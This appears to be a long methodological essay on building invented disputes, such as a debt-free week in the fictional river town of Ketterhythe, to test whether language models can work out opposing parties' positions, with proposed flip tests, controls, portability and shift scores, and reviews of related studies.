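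The scattered votes on court cases are what we would expect from a model that identifies positions by their wording and can't infer whom a legal ruling would help. But the Supreme Court decides many cases unanimously or almost unanimously, and a judge is supposed to follow the law even when the result suits the other side. A model that applied the law well might therefore also agree with each party about half the time.

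The prompts also asked what the model itself would decide, but describing a disagreement depends on predicting other people. A model could vote erratically and still predict exactly how the judges would divide. A more informative test would give a model a case decided after its training cutoff, with the judges' names removed, and ask which interests would favour each side and why. The model would have to answer from the facts of the case, or at least from similar cases.

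The same study contains a hint that the consistency comes from post-training. It compared three models before and after that stage. Their survey answers were at least as mixed as the median voter's before post-training and about as consistent as a strong partisan's afterwards. All three also moved to the left. These results concern the models' own stated opinions. A model may have a good idea of other people's opinions without having settled ones of its own, or the reverse, so a firm position on gun control is poor evidence that a model understands the people who disagree with it.

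### Knowing who cares more, but not how much

Models' knowledge of real camps can also be uneven in a way that suggests where it came from. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about eight political parties in Japan and South Korea. They checked the answers against election manifestos, for which trained readers had worked out the percentage of text about each issue. These percentages measure how much a party emphasises an issue, not which side it takes.

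In one version, the models had to rate how much attention a single party gives an issue on a four-level scale, from hardly mentioned (under 1% of its manifesto) to a core priority (over 10%). They chose the right level 22.4% of the time. Always choosing the lowest level would have been right 37.9% of the time. Some models, especially Claude Sonnet, often replied that they didn't know, but leaving out those replies raises the models' accuracy only to about 26%.

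In the other version, the models had to name which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue. They were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. Even when the models misplaced parties, they often had them in the right order, because they tended to rate every party's emphasis too high.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that this reflects what people write about politics. Writers often say that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals do, but hardly ever what share of a manifesto is about welfare. A model trained on such articles would learn how the parties rank but not the size of those shares. This is plausible, although the study covers only two countries, and the models may have had trouble matching what they had learned to a four-level scale.

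If the models could rank the parties because other people had already compared them in print, there is reason to doubt that they could do the same in an invented dispute. No one has compared Sarnholt's jar makers with its cup makers, so a model would have to work out which group cares more about the kiln from the number of broken jars and the number of cups that need storing.

The models did much better when the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, placing the parties correctly 95.6% of the time. They could clearly interpret the scale and use information they had just read. But that prompt contained the answers, whereas the facts about Sarnholt don't state what the cup makers want, so the model has to work that out itself.

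## How should an invented dispute be built, and its essays scored?

A good invented dispute gives enough facts for a careful reader to infer each party's position, without stating any of the positions. If a tester writes that the cup makers oppose the new firing schedule, the model only has to repeat it. The tester still has to mention the shelves, because nobody could work out the objection without them.

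A tester could build and use one as follows:

1. Work out who would gain and who would lose from a proposal, and why.
2. Put the circumstances on a short fact sheet, without the positions.
3. Ask a few people to work out the positions from the sheet, and rewrite it if they disagree.
4. Check that the dispute isn't a real one under another name.
5. Write three companion sheets: one with a single fact changed, one in which nobody has reason to support the proposal, and one about a real dispute.
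6. Collect about 20 essays on each sheet, each in a new conversation.
7. Have people score the essays without knowing which positions the tester expects.
8. Ask the model about a new proposal in the same setting.

Researchers have published methods for building scenarios from causes, changing one fact at a time, checking for novelty and repeating samples, but for other kinds of test. The one-sided control, the portability rate and the shift score are proposed here in the forms given below, and still need to be tested.

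### A week without debt collectors

Suppose a river town called Ketterhythe bars debt collection for one week each midwinter, and its council proposes moving the week to harvest. The ferry crews owe money to the kiln owners in midwinter, and the kiln owners owe money to the clay diggers at harvest.

The crews now get an extra week to pay and would lose it, so they should oppose the move. The diggers should oppose it too, because they would have to wait a week for their money at harvest. The kiln owners should support it, since they could collect from the crews on time and pay the diggers late.

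It is tempting to treat this dispute as a stock conflict between old custom and progress. In such an essay, some residents cherish the midwinter tradition, others want to move with the times, and the debts hardly matter.

A small formula gives the expected positions:

gain = (O_h − C_h) − (O_m − C_m)

O is 1 if a party owes money in a given season and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 if somebody owes the party money in that season and 0 if nobody does. The letters h and m stand for harvest and midwinter. A week without collection helps debtors and hurts creditors, so O − C is what the week is worth to a party in that season. The formula subtracts the midwinter value from the harvest value, which gives (0 − 0) − (1 − 0) = −1 for the crews, (0 − 1) − (0 − 0) = −1 for the diggers, and (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2 for the kiln owners.

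The formula ignores the size of the debts. That would be a problem if a party had one debt that made the move attractive and another that made it unattractive, but nobody in Ketterhythe does. A tester should look for disputes like this, because readers can agree on the positions without comparing the sizes of the debts.

### From causes to a story

The idea of starting with causes and adding the story later comes from research on how models understand people. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used it to write moral dilemmas. They began with a diagram in which an action leads to something good and something harmful, and varied three features of it:

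- The harm is either a means to the good outcome or a side effect.
- The harm either depends on what the person does or would happen anyway.
- The person either acts or fails to stop somebody else from acting.

Each feature has two options, which makes eight versions of every dilemma. GPT-4 filled in the people, places and events, and the researchers joined its sentences into stories. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents would lose the use of it for a while. In one version they keep the park if Noor does nothing, and in another they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction work. The rest of the story is the same, so any difference in how readers judge Noor must come from whether the harm was avoidable. The full set has 50 scenarios and 400 stories.

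Fränken and colleagues then asked 100 people to judge stories from ten of the scenarios. People found an action less acceptable when the harm was avoidable, and also when the harm was a means to the good outcome. GPT-4 and Claude 2 followed the same pattern.

The effects were weak, however. The researchers suggest that some readers may have thought the harm unavoidable in every version, because the story didn't rule out somebody else renovating the park if Noor didn't. An invented dispute can have a similar loophole. In Ketterhythe, the crews would gain nothing from the midwinter rule if the kiln owners could bring the boat rent forward by a week, so the fact sheet has to say that the dates are fixed.

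GPT-4 also had trouble following the diagram. When the researchers asked for harm as a means and harm as a side effect in one reply, it didn't reliably keep the two apart, so they had to request each separately and supervise that stage. Current models would probably do better, but a tester who has a model write disputes should still check by hand that each sheet matches its diagram.

### What goes on the fact sheet

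> *This is an example of a fact sheet.* For one week each midwinter, nobody in the river town of Ketterhythe may demand payment of a debt. Anyone who owes money that week can pay when it ends, at no extra charge. There is a busy market on the last day of every week. The ferry crews rent their boats from the kiln owners, and the year's rent falls due in the midwinter week. The kiln owners buy clay from the diggers, and the year's bill falls due in the first week of harvest. Long contracts fix both dates. None of the three groups has any other large debts. The council is considering moving the week without debt collection from midwinter to the first week of harvest.

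The sheet includes the market to show why one week matters, since it gives anyone with a debt one more good day to earn the money. The sheet doesn't describe the midwinter rule as a tradition or the proposal as a reform, because either word would suggest the template. It also gives no reason for the council's interest, because the model could copy a stated reason into the essay as the case for the move.

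Two published datasets use similar sheets. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA* to study how models memorise facts. They had GPT-4o expand short premises into "fictsheets", which list the people, events, places and times in an invented scenario. GPT-4o then wrote news articles, blog posts and other documents from each one. Fictsheets also list the reasons things happened, which a sheet for a balanced essay has to leave out.

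*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines whether models trust unreliable sources. It uses realistic but invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that a model can't have learned about them beforehand. One is a federal institute for disability prevention, whose annual budget is $11 billion in an encyclopedia entry and $9.5 billion in a piece of fan fiction. A model that gives either figure must have taken it from the document.

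Ahdritz and Kleiman also designed their test as a generator, so that they can replace the documents from time to time. Anyone who tests models on invented disputes will need to do the same, because a published fact sheet can end up in the training text of later models. For example, the diagram behind Ketterhythe could be reused for a dispute about when a valley's dams close or when its pastures open.

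If a model also invents the disputes, it may keep inventing the same one. For *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) wrote negotiation games for language models, using a prompt to generate new settings. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* and found that all five original games were about construction projects. They ran the prompt ten more times and got ten more construction projects. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the settings became more varied and included a military budget and the planning of a conference.

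Using a model to invent the parties may cause a subtler problem. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method in which GPT-5 creates pairs of stakeholders with opposing interests. This guarantees a disagreement, but a model will presumably choose opponents it already associates with each other, such as landlords and tenants. Another model trained on similar text could then write their opposing arguments without using the facts of the dispute.

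### Stated and unstated interests

The fact sheet leaves out what each party wants because models already follow stated interests well. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a model play the representatives of three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. The representatives voted on plans with known payoffs. When an offer would have taken points from one group, that group's representative voted no, which happened on all 83 such offers. All three representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group.

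In the negotiation games, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave each of six parties a secret table of scores for the possible outcomes. GPT-4 argued for or against strict environmental protection according to its party's scores, although its training might have inclined it to one side.

In a test closer to an invented dispute, they also asked the models, before the negotiations began, to guess which outcomes the other parties preferred from a description of the project and the parties. GPT-4 guessed 61% correctly and GPT-3.5 guessed 42%. GPT-4 did fairly well without seeing the other parties' scores, but the parties included familiar types such as an environmental group and a labour union, so some of the correct guesses may have come from what such groups usually want. That knowledge would be less help in guessing what ferry crews think of a week without debt collection, because they have no well-known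 position on it.

### How new should the dispute be?

The easiest way to invent a dispute is to give a real debate new names. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) set a debate in an invented town, Aldenvale, so that its models would have no strong opinion about it. But the debate was over whether to favour rail or roads, which people have argued about for generations. The new name was enough for studying how opinions spread, but it wouldn't prevent a model from recalling the usual arguments.

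Renaming also had little effect on the negotiation games. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the names of the parties and issues but kept the relationships between them, GPT-4 reached a deal in 86% of the games, compared with 81% before. With about 20 games of each kind, that is a difference of about one game. GPT-4 may have worked from the payoffs in both versions, or it may have recognised the exercise both times.

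A tester could also use a real dispute that began after the model's training cutoff. Its advantage over an invented one is that real people have taken sides, so the tester can compare the essay with their arguments. But a new dispute can be about an old subject, as with the recent magazine forums. The tester also needs to know the training cutoff, which some companies don't disclose.

The most novel disputes give people interests that come from the setting. Sarnholt does this only partly, since broken jars and full shelves are ordinary troubles in an unusual combination. Ketterhythe does it more fully, because the crews' interest depends on a rule that few readers will know. In a dispute like this, the model can still use general knowledge, such as that people in debt like more time to pay, but it has to combine that knowledge with the dates on the sheet.

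Research on invented languages suggests that unusual structure matters more than unusual names. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) asked models to rearrange English sentences to fit the grammar of made-up languages. The models did better with grammatical patterns that are common among the world's languages than with rare ones. Few languages put the object first, for example, though this is in principle no harder than putting the verb last. If disputes work the same way, essays should be worse when the alliances are unusual, even if the reasoning is no harder.

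A tester who uses all three levels can see where the essays get worse. If they are good on renamed debates but lack substance on Ketterhythe, the model probably depends on familiar arguments. Recall is a poor explanation for the essays' quality if they are equally good on both.

### Searching for an earlier version

Invented names are simple to check by searching for them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) searched the web for each of its made-up people, companies and objects, and found no matches. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) searched the Pile, the open text collection on which its models had trained. Depending on the category, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between zero and two times. Accidental matches were most common in the category about people's places of birth and death,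 so it may be safer to identify people by trade than by name.

For longer passages there are tools that search enormous amounts of text. *Infini-gram mini*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), covers about 46 terabytes, mostly from the web. They used it to check whether test questions had leaked onto the internet. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, and calculated the share of strings that appear at least once in the collection:

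η = (strings that appear at least once) / (all strings)

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. If a fact sheet contained 120 of these strings and 6 appeared somewhere, η would be 5%. A few matches are harmless, because phrases such as "the council is considering" are common.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can search a model's training text for wording from the essay instead of the sheet. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the ones with the rarest words, and displays the documents that contain them. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the largest of the OLMo models, whose makers publish their training data. A tester could use it to see whether an essay on Ketterhythe repeats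 sentences from an article on, say, payday loans. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

The training data of most leading models is secret, so a tester has to use open web text as a stand-in. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the checks on its invented drugs and diseases make an accidental match less likely but can't guarantee that a string was absent from a model's training.

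Text search is also bad at detecting real debates retold with new names, which are what the tester most needs to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same problem in computer code. OLMoTrace, a text-search tool, was good at finding the source of very short snippets, but when variables had been renamed, it fell far behind another method on snippets of more than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks the match into fragments that many documents share. This kind of search would miss an old dispute about Sunday trading retold with ferry crews and kiln owners.

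People are better at noticing when an invented dispute resembles a real one. The tester could give the sheet to several readers and ask each to name the nearest real debate and match its parties to those in Ketterhythe. Some would probably mention the debate over France's ban on most winter evictions. That debate sets tenants against landlords, so it suggests that the crews want to keep the midwinter rule, but it has nobody like the diggers. If a real debate gave the right position for every party, the tester should change the dispute, because a model could get every position right by copying that debate.

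The last check is whether the model can answer without the invented facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model answer each of their questions with and without the fictional document. They kept only the questions it couldn't answer without the document and removed duplicates, which reduced 7,500 questions to 3,036. For Ketterhythe, the tester would name the proposal and the three groups, leave out the debts, and ask the model who would support the move.

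This check might expose a weakness in the example. Crews and diggers sound like workers, and kiln owners sound like employers. A model that habitually sets workers against owners would put all three groups on the right side without using any information about their debts. Correct placement in the original essays is therefore weak evidence that the model used the debts, and the tester needs a version of the dispute in which the habit gives the wrong answer.

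### Changing one fact

In a flip test, the tester changes one fact that should make a party switch sides, then checks whether the party switches in the essay. For Ketterhythe, the tester would replace the sentence about boat rent with this one: "The ferry crews' only debts are repair bills from a boatyard in another town, which fall due in the first week of harvest." The crews would then gain from the move, so the essay should have them support it alongside the kiln owners.

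The diggers should keep their position, because nothing has changed for them. The kiln owners should also keep theirs, but with one fewer reason, because they no longer have rent to collect in midwinter. Their score in the formula therefore falls from 2 to 1. An essay that says they support the move because they want to collect the boat rent would have the right position for the wrong reason.

The boatyard is in another town because a local one would be a fourth party with its own objection. Small changes often have side effects like this, so the tester should check the diagram again after each change.

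The altered tasks described earlier belong to an older practice of testing language programs with small edits that change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes that experts make such edits to existing test questions. It distinguishes them from adversarial examples, which are edits that make a program answer wrongly without changing the right answer.

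The tester should also try an edit that ought to make no difference, because a model may change its essay just because something on the sheet changed. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) includes an edit of this kind in its test of whether models can follow what people believe. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. In the control version, a musician starts to play instead, and the milk stays the same. A similar edit to the Ketterhythe sheet could have the crews paint their boats green.

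### A proposal with no supporters

In the one-sided control, every household in Ketterhythe owes money only to a lender in another city, and every debt falls due in midwinter. Nobody in the town has any payments due at harvest. Moving the week would take away everyone's protection and give them nothing in return, so each household gets −1 in the formula. The table gives the expected positions in all three versions.

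| Party | Original sheet | Crews owe only at harvest | Everyone owes an outside lender in midwinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry crews | oppose | support | oppose |
| Kiln owners | support | support | oppose |
| Clay diggers | oppose | oppose | oppose |

A model asked for a balanced essay on the third version can either point out that nobody in the town seems to gain or make up some residents who want to modernise the calendar. A good essay might mention that the lender would gain from the move. The request should therefore ask about people in the town, so that the lender doesn't count as a second side.

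As in the surveys about invented laws, the wording of the request matters, because a model that invents a second side may just be following the instructions. For half of the essays, the tester should add a sentence to the request that allows the model to say there is little disagreement. If the invented supporters disappear from those essays, the model could detect that the dispute was one-sided. If they remain, it is more likely to be filling in a pattern.

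Permission might not be enough, though. In a loosely similar task from *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models a single untrustworthy document, asked a question whose answer was in the document, and told them to abstain unless they had a reliable source. Every model answered more than 35% of the time, and most answered nearly every time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and copying a figure is different from inventing a group of residents. But in both cases a model has to leave out something that the request seems to call for.

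Scorers should allow for reasons that the sheet doesn't exclude. For example, somebody might prefer a harvest week because the courts are busy then. An essay can reasonably offer this as a possibility, but if it states that "many residents" feel this way, it has invented a side.

### A real dispute for comparison

A model might write a poor essay on Ketterhythe because it writes poor essays about everything. To rule this out, the tester also needs its essays on a real dispute of the same kind. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses similar matching to test whether models can tell real things from fictional ones. It pairs each made-up mineral with a real one, and does the same for rivers, so the topic can't explain a difference between the results for real and fictional things.

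Ketterhythe could be matched with a real dispute over whether France should shorten its winter ban on evictions. The parties could be tenants, landlords and the councils that have to house people who lose their homes. The tester would write the sheet for the real dispute in the same form, with three parties and about the same number of facts, without stating anyone's position. Otherwise the essay on the real dispute might be better only because its sheet was longer.

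The comparison will never be exact, because a model can draw on outside knowledge of France but not of Ketterhythe. Scorers should therefore judge how well the reasons fit the parties and ignore how many there are.

### Counting portable reasons

All the scores from here on are illustrative. Suppose an essay on Ketterhythe gives 12 reasons, counting both sides. A scorer takes each one, replaces the names, and asks whether it would serve equally well in an essay on an unrelated dispute, such as the one about the bus timetable. "The change would bring long-term benefits" would. "The crews would have to pay their rent before the market instead of after it" would not. If 9 of the 12 reasons are portable, then:

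portability rate = 9 / 12 = 0.75

The tester should choose the comparison dispute in advance, because the rate depends on it. "Creditors need their money on time" makes no sense in an argument about buses, but it would fit almost any argument about debt. A second comparison, with a closer dispute such as one about late rent, would catch such stock arguments. A reason that fits the late-rent dispute but not the bus dispute is probably a stock argument, and one that fits both is probably template filler.

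A rate of 0.75 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because people also use general reasons, often effectively. The tester should therefore have a few people write essays from the same sheet. If their rate is 0.3, the model's essay is unusually short on specifics. If it is 0.7, the sheet probably doesn't contain enough facts.

The portability rate also misses reasons that are specific but wrong. An essay could claim that the diggers want the move because they pay boat rent. That reason would make no sense in a dispute about buses, so it lowers the rate and makes the essay look better. Scorers need a separate mark for reasons that contradict the sheet.

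### Measuring the shift

The flip test compares groups of essays, because a single essay could have the crews on the right side by luck. The tester collects 20 essays on the original sheet and 20 on the changed one, and counts how many present the crews as supporters of the move:

shift = (share of changed essays with the party as supporters) − (share of original essays with the party as supporters)

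If the crews are supporters in 2 of the 20 original essays and 15 of the 20 changed ones, their shift is 0.75 − 0.10, or 0.65. A perfect score would be 1.

The test should compare the crews' shift with that of the diggers, whose position should not change. If the diggers support the move in 1 original essay and 2 changed ones, their shift is 0.05. The model has then changed the crews' position and left the diggers' almost unchanged, as the facts require. If the diggers' shift were also 0.65, the changed sheet would have made the model more favourable to the move in general, and the crews' shift would be weak evidence about the effect of debts.

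A shift near zero can have several causes, and the original counts help to tell them apart. A model that always sets workers against owners would make the crews supporters in almost none of the 40 essays, while one that assigns sides at random would do so in about half of each group. Some essays may leave the crews out or describe them as divided, and the tester should report those separately.

Twenty essays per sheet is in line with earlier studies. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each of their negotiation experiments 20 times, and Fränken and colleagues collected 20 answers from GPT-4 for each prompt. It is enough to detect a large shift but not to measure it precisely. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares and n essays in each group, the standard error is roughly:

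√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For the crews this is about 0.12, so a 95% range for the shift is about 0.42 to 0.88. With five essays per sheet and the same shares, the range would be about twice as wide.

More essays on Ketterhythe would narrow the range only for Ketterhythe. To draw conclusions about invented disputes in general, a tester needs many different ones. Ten disputes with 20 essays per sheet would be more informative than one dispute with 200. The order of the facts should also vary from essay to essay, since models can be sensitive to it.

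### Who should score the essays?

People should do at least part of the scoring. Automatic judges tend to prefer common arguments, which is a serious fault in a test for portable reasons. QUDsim can compare the outlines of two essays, but it removes the details that matter here. Language models may also have trouble judging positions. In the Aldenvale study, the simulated residents' opinions started with an average in the exact middle of the scale. When Akbar and colleagues made all the residents easy to persuade, opinions should have settled near the middle, but with two of the four models they ended up close to one extreme, because those models consistently leaned one way when expressing or reading opinions.

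A model can still help score large numbers of essays if people check a sample of its work. Srinivas and colleagues had two people label some of the completions a model had already judged. The model agreed with them 94% of the time on whether a completion was true and 87% of the time on whether it was specific. Specificity is closer to portability and was harder to judge.

The scorers shouldn't know which model wrote an essay or which positions the tester expects. They will often be able to tell whether an essay was written from the original sheet or the changed one, because essays on the changed sheet may mention repair bills. That does little harm as long as they don't know how the tester expects the crews' positions to change. For the portability rate, the tester can hide more by giving the scorers single reasons in random order, with the names already replaced and reasons from human essays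 mixed in.

Two people should score everything independently. Gandhi and colleagues did this when two of them rated their stories, and they agreed on 94% of them about whether the story followed its intended structure. Raw agreement can be misleading, however. If two scorers each called 75% of reasons portable at random, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance:

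κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the scorers agreed on 85% of the reasons, κ would be (0.85 − 0.625)/0.375, or 0.6. That is usable, but the tester should probably discuss some examples with the scorers and tighten the definition of a portable reason.

### Asking about a new proposal

An essay covers only one proposal, and a model might get the positions right for a shallow reason. The tester can follow it with a question that rearranges the sides. Using the original sheet, for example, the tester could ask how each group would respond if the council kept the midwinter week and added a second one at harvest. The crews keep their protection and have no debts at harvest, so they have no reason to object. The diggers should oppose the plan because they would still have to wait for their money. The kiln owners should support it because they gain a week at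 harvest and lose nothing.

The crews and the diggers were allies in the essay, but the new proposal divides them. A model that has grouped them as workers, or as defenders of tradition, will probably keep them on the same side. The tester should ask the question twice, once after the essay and once in a new conversation with only the fact sheet. A mistake after the essay is harder to interpret, because the model may be sticking to the sides it has already written down.

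Another useful question is which single change of fact would win over the diggers. One good answer is that the kiln owners could pay them before harvest begins. "Better communication from the council" is a weaker answer because it could apply to many other disputes and wouldn't get the diggers their money any sooner.

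## When does the test give the wrong answer?

A model can pass every check described so far without working out much about the dispute, and a model that could work it out may still write an essay with little substance. Some of these errors can be fixed, while others can only be made easier to notice.

### A quarrel the tester has never heard of

An invented dispute may closely match an obscure real one. Readers can look for resemblances, but the training text contains far more disputes than any group of readers knows about, including those in parish minutes, court records and forums for allotment holders. If one of these involved a pause in debt collection and two layers of creditors, a model could reuse its sides and arguments with the names changed. The model's essay on the debt-free week in Ketterhythe would then be specific and correct even though the model hadn't worked out the opposing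 views itself.

The flip test gives some protection against copying, because an essay copied from the old case should keep the ferry crews on the same side even when the due date for their debts moves to harvest. If the model adapts the old case correctly, it has done much of the reasoning itself. But nobody can completely rule out copying while the training text is secret.

### When the fact sheet does the work

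A fact sheet can also give away the arguments. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five open models 30 questions on controversial subjects, with and without a few one-sentence arguments for one answer. When asked directly, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 3 of the questions without the arguments and to 13 with them. It answered yes to only 2 when the arguments came from a different question on the same kind of subject. So the model seems to have responded to the content of the arguments rather than just agreeing with whatever it thought the user believed.

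The study measured the models' own answers, most of which didn't switch to the side the arguments supported. Still, it suggests that a sentence on the sheet that is close to an argument will influence the essay. The Ketterhythe sheet has this weakness because it states that debtors can pay when the week ends, then mentions a busy market on the last day. A model only has to join the two sentences to explain why the crews value the extra week.

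A tester could delete the market from the sheet and collect more essays. The crews should still oppose the move, since a later payment is useful without the market, but the essays should no longer make the point about the market. Scorers could also mark whether each reason repeats one sentence from the sheet or combines several.

### Words that signal a side

Loaded words can push a model towards one side even when the sheet contains no arguments. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political questions from the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote each question in two versions that differed only in their political vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They found what they call ideological mimicry, in which the models' answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The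 average shift was 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

Changing the words reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. When the models answered in their own words, the rates were 9.8% and 1.2%. These rates are probably the better guide for essays, although the one for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which automatic judge scored the answers.

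Assumptions built into a question affected the answers more than vocabulary did. For example, one version of a question about immigration might first mention pressure on public services, while the other first mentions economic growth. Pairs like this shifted the answers by 1.14 points on average. Some of that shift may be models responding to the assumption itself, which is reasonable when the question is leading.

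A tester writing about Ketterhythe might carelessly call the midwinter week a "safeguard" or a "loophole". "Safeguard" suggests that somebody needs protecting, most obviously the crews, so a model could put them on the correct side without considering when their rent falls due. The study doesn't test this directly, because it measured which side the models took themselves, not how they assigned sides to other people. Its vocabulary also came from long political fights, whereas the vocabulary of an invented dispute comes from the tester.

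The tester can remedy this with little work by writing the sheet once with "safeguard" and once with "loophole", keeping the facts the same, and calculating the shift for each party. The shift should be close to zero.

### Disputes written by a model

Testers who need dozens of disputes may fill in a standard form or have a model write them. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compares the two methods for political questions. The templated prompts insert a topic phrase into a fixed sentence, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the synthetic ones, using real users' prompts as examples. GPT 5.4 mini answered both kinds, and three other models scored its answers from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

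Even templates meant to be neutral distorted the results. Answers to neutral templated prompts were 0.48 points from the middle on average, compared with 0.07 for the prompts Claude wrote. On requests for information about climate change, answers to the templated prompts scored −1.63 and answers to Claude's prompts scored −0.39, where negative numbers mean more urgency. Chalkidis attributes much of the gap to the phrases inserted into the templates. The phrase "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" has to fit into fifty different sentences, and it seems to imply that a response is needed.

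Prompts written by a model have a different weakness because, as Chalkidis points out, they all share that model's style and its portrayal of how partisans sound. In early trials, Claude wrote mostly about the United States until it was instructed not to. The study did not measure how much such patterns affected the answers.

Shared habits could matter a great deal for invented disputes, because the model being tested may have the same associations as a related model that invented the parties. Chalkidis suggests mixing prompts from several models. A tester could do this, add disputes written by people, and compare scores according to who wrote the dispute. If Claude's essays were much better on disputes invented by Claude, shared habits would be a likely explanation.

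### Too little to argue about

Hollow essays can mislead too, sometimes because the tester gave the model too little information. Suppose the tester writes on the sheet only that Ketterhythe may move its week without debt collection. The model is then much like people who were asked about an invented law and guessed its meaning from the title. It can write about tradition and progress, or it can make up some debts, which would be worse.

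A sheet can also contain plenty of facts but give nobody much reason to care. If the boat rent were only an hour's wages, a week's delay would hardly matter, and an essay full of mild, vague concerns would be fairly accurate. Having people write essays from the same sheet would reveal both problems.

Short essays cause a similar problem. In a balanced essay of 150 words, the introduction and conclusion might take 50, which leaves about 33 for each of the three groups in Ketterhythe. A writer can state the crews' position in that space but can hardly explain the rent, the market and the fixed contract.

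Asking for a longer essay solves the problem of space. Asking for reasons based on the facts helps more, but it also reveals what the tester is looking for. It's best to make the two requests in separate conversations. If the model writes filler when asked only for a longer essay but gives good reasons when asked for them, it can connect the parties to the facts but doesn't do so by default.

### Trained to be even-handed

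A model may be able to work out a disagreement and still describe it blandly because its developer has trained it to be careful about politics. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and honesty (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version drops most of the detailed style guidance but keeps the rule that models should approach questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem likely to welcome it.

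*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. In the answer OpenAI labels good, supporters say the ruling restores judges' responsibility and checks the agencies' power, while critics say it weakens expert regulation and will lead to more lawsuits. In the one it labels bad, the model complains that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

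The good answer has the same outline as the hollow essay on Sarnholt's kiln, with supporters on one side and critics on the other. But most of its reasons are about courts and agencies and wouldn't make sense in a dispute over a bus timetable, so OpenAI isn't asking for hollow reasons. A model could still learn the outline more thoroughly than the habit of finding specific reasons, because the outline is the same every time. The Spec also describes an aim, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't fully meet it yet.

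One of Anthropic's published character traits could affect the Ketterhythe essays more directly. A model with this trait is meant to acknowledge traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views when discussing cultural or social change. A model that applied this to the midwinter week would write about custom and progress, the stock conflict the dispute was designed to avoid, even if the model could have followed the debts. Anthropic describes the list of traits as experimental and regularly revises it, so current models may not have been trained on this one.

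The guidelines don't justify every invented side, though. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. In the one-sided version of Ketterhythe, where everyone in town loses from the move, a model following this guideline could say that the residents have little to disagree about.

Tests of even-handedness are unlikely to catch hollow essays, because they mostly measure symmetry. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, but a high score is weak evidence that the reasons on either side are good. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a more serious problem with GPT-5 as a grader. It sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. Using a grader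 like this in training could reward hollow answers, though Anthropic doesn't say that it has done so.

A tester can partly separate a model's manner from its ability. Anthropic's app adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation, but developers who connect to Claude directly can use their own instructions, so the tester can compare essays written with and without the neutrality instructions. Removing them doesn't undo the model's training. A better check is to ask for each group's case separately, as that group would put it, without asking for balance. If the diggers' case includes the extra week they would wait for their money, and the balanced essay mentions only "concerns among some workers", the request for balance is probably causing the vagueness.

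### What if the model had no post-training?

Researchers can find out whether post-training causes hollow essays by testing the same model before and after it. This is possible with some open-weight models because their makers release both versions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their own study couldn't identify the origin of ideological mimicry, and that finding it would require this kind of comparison.

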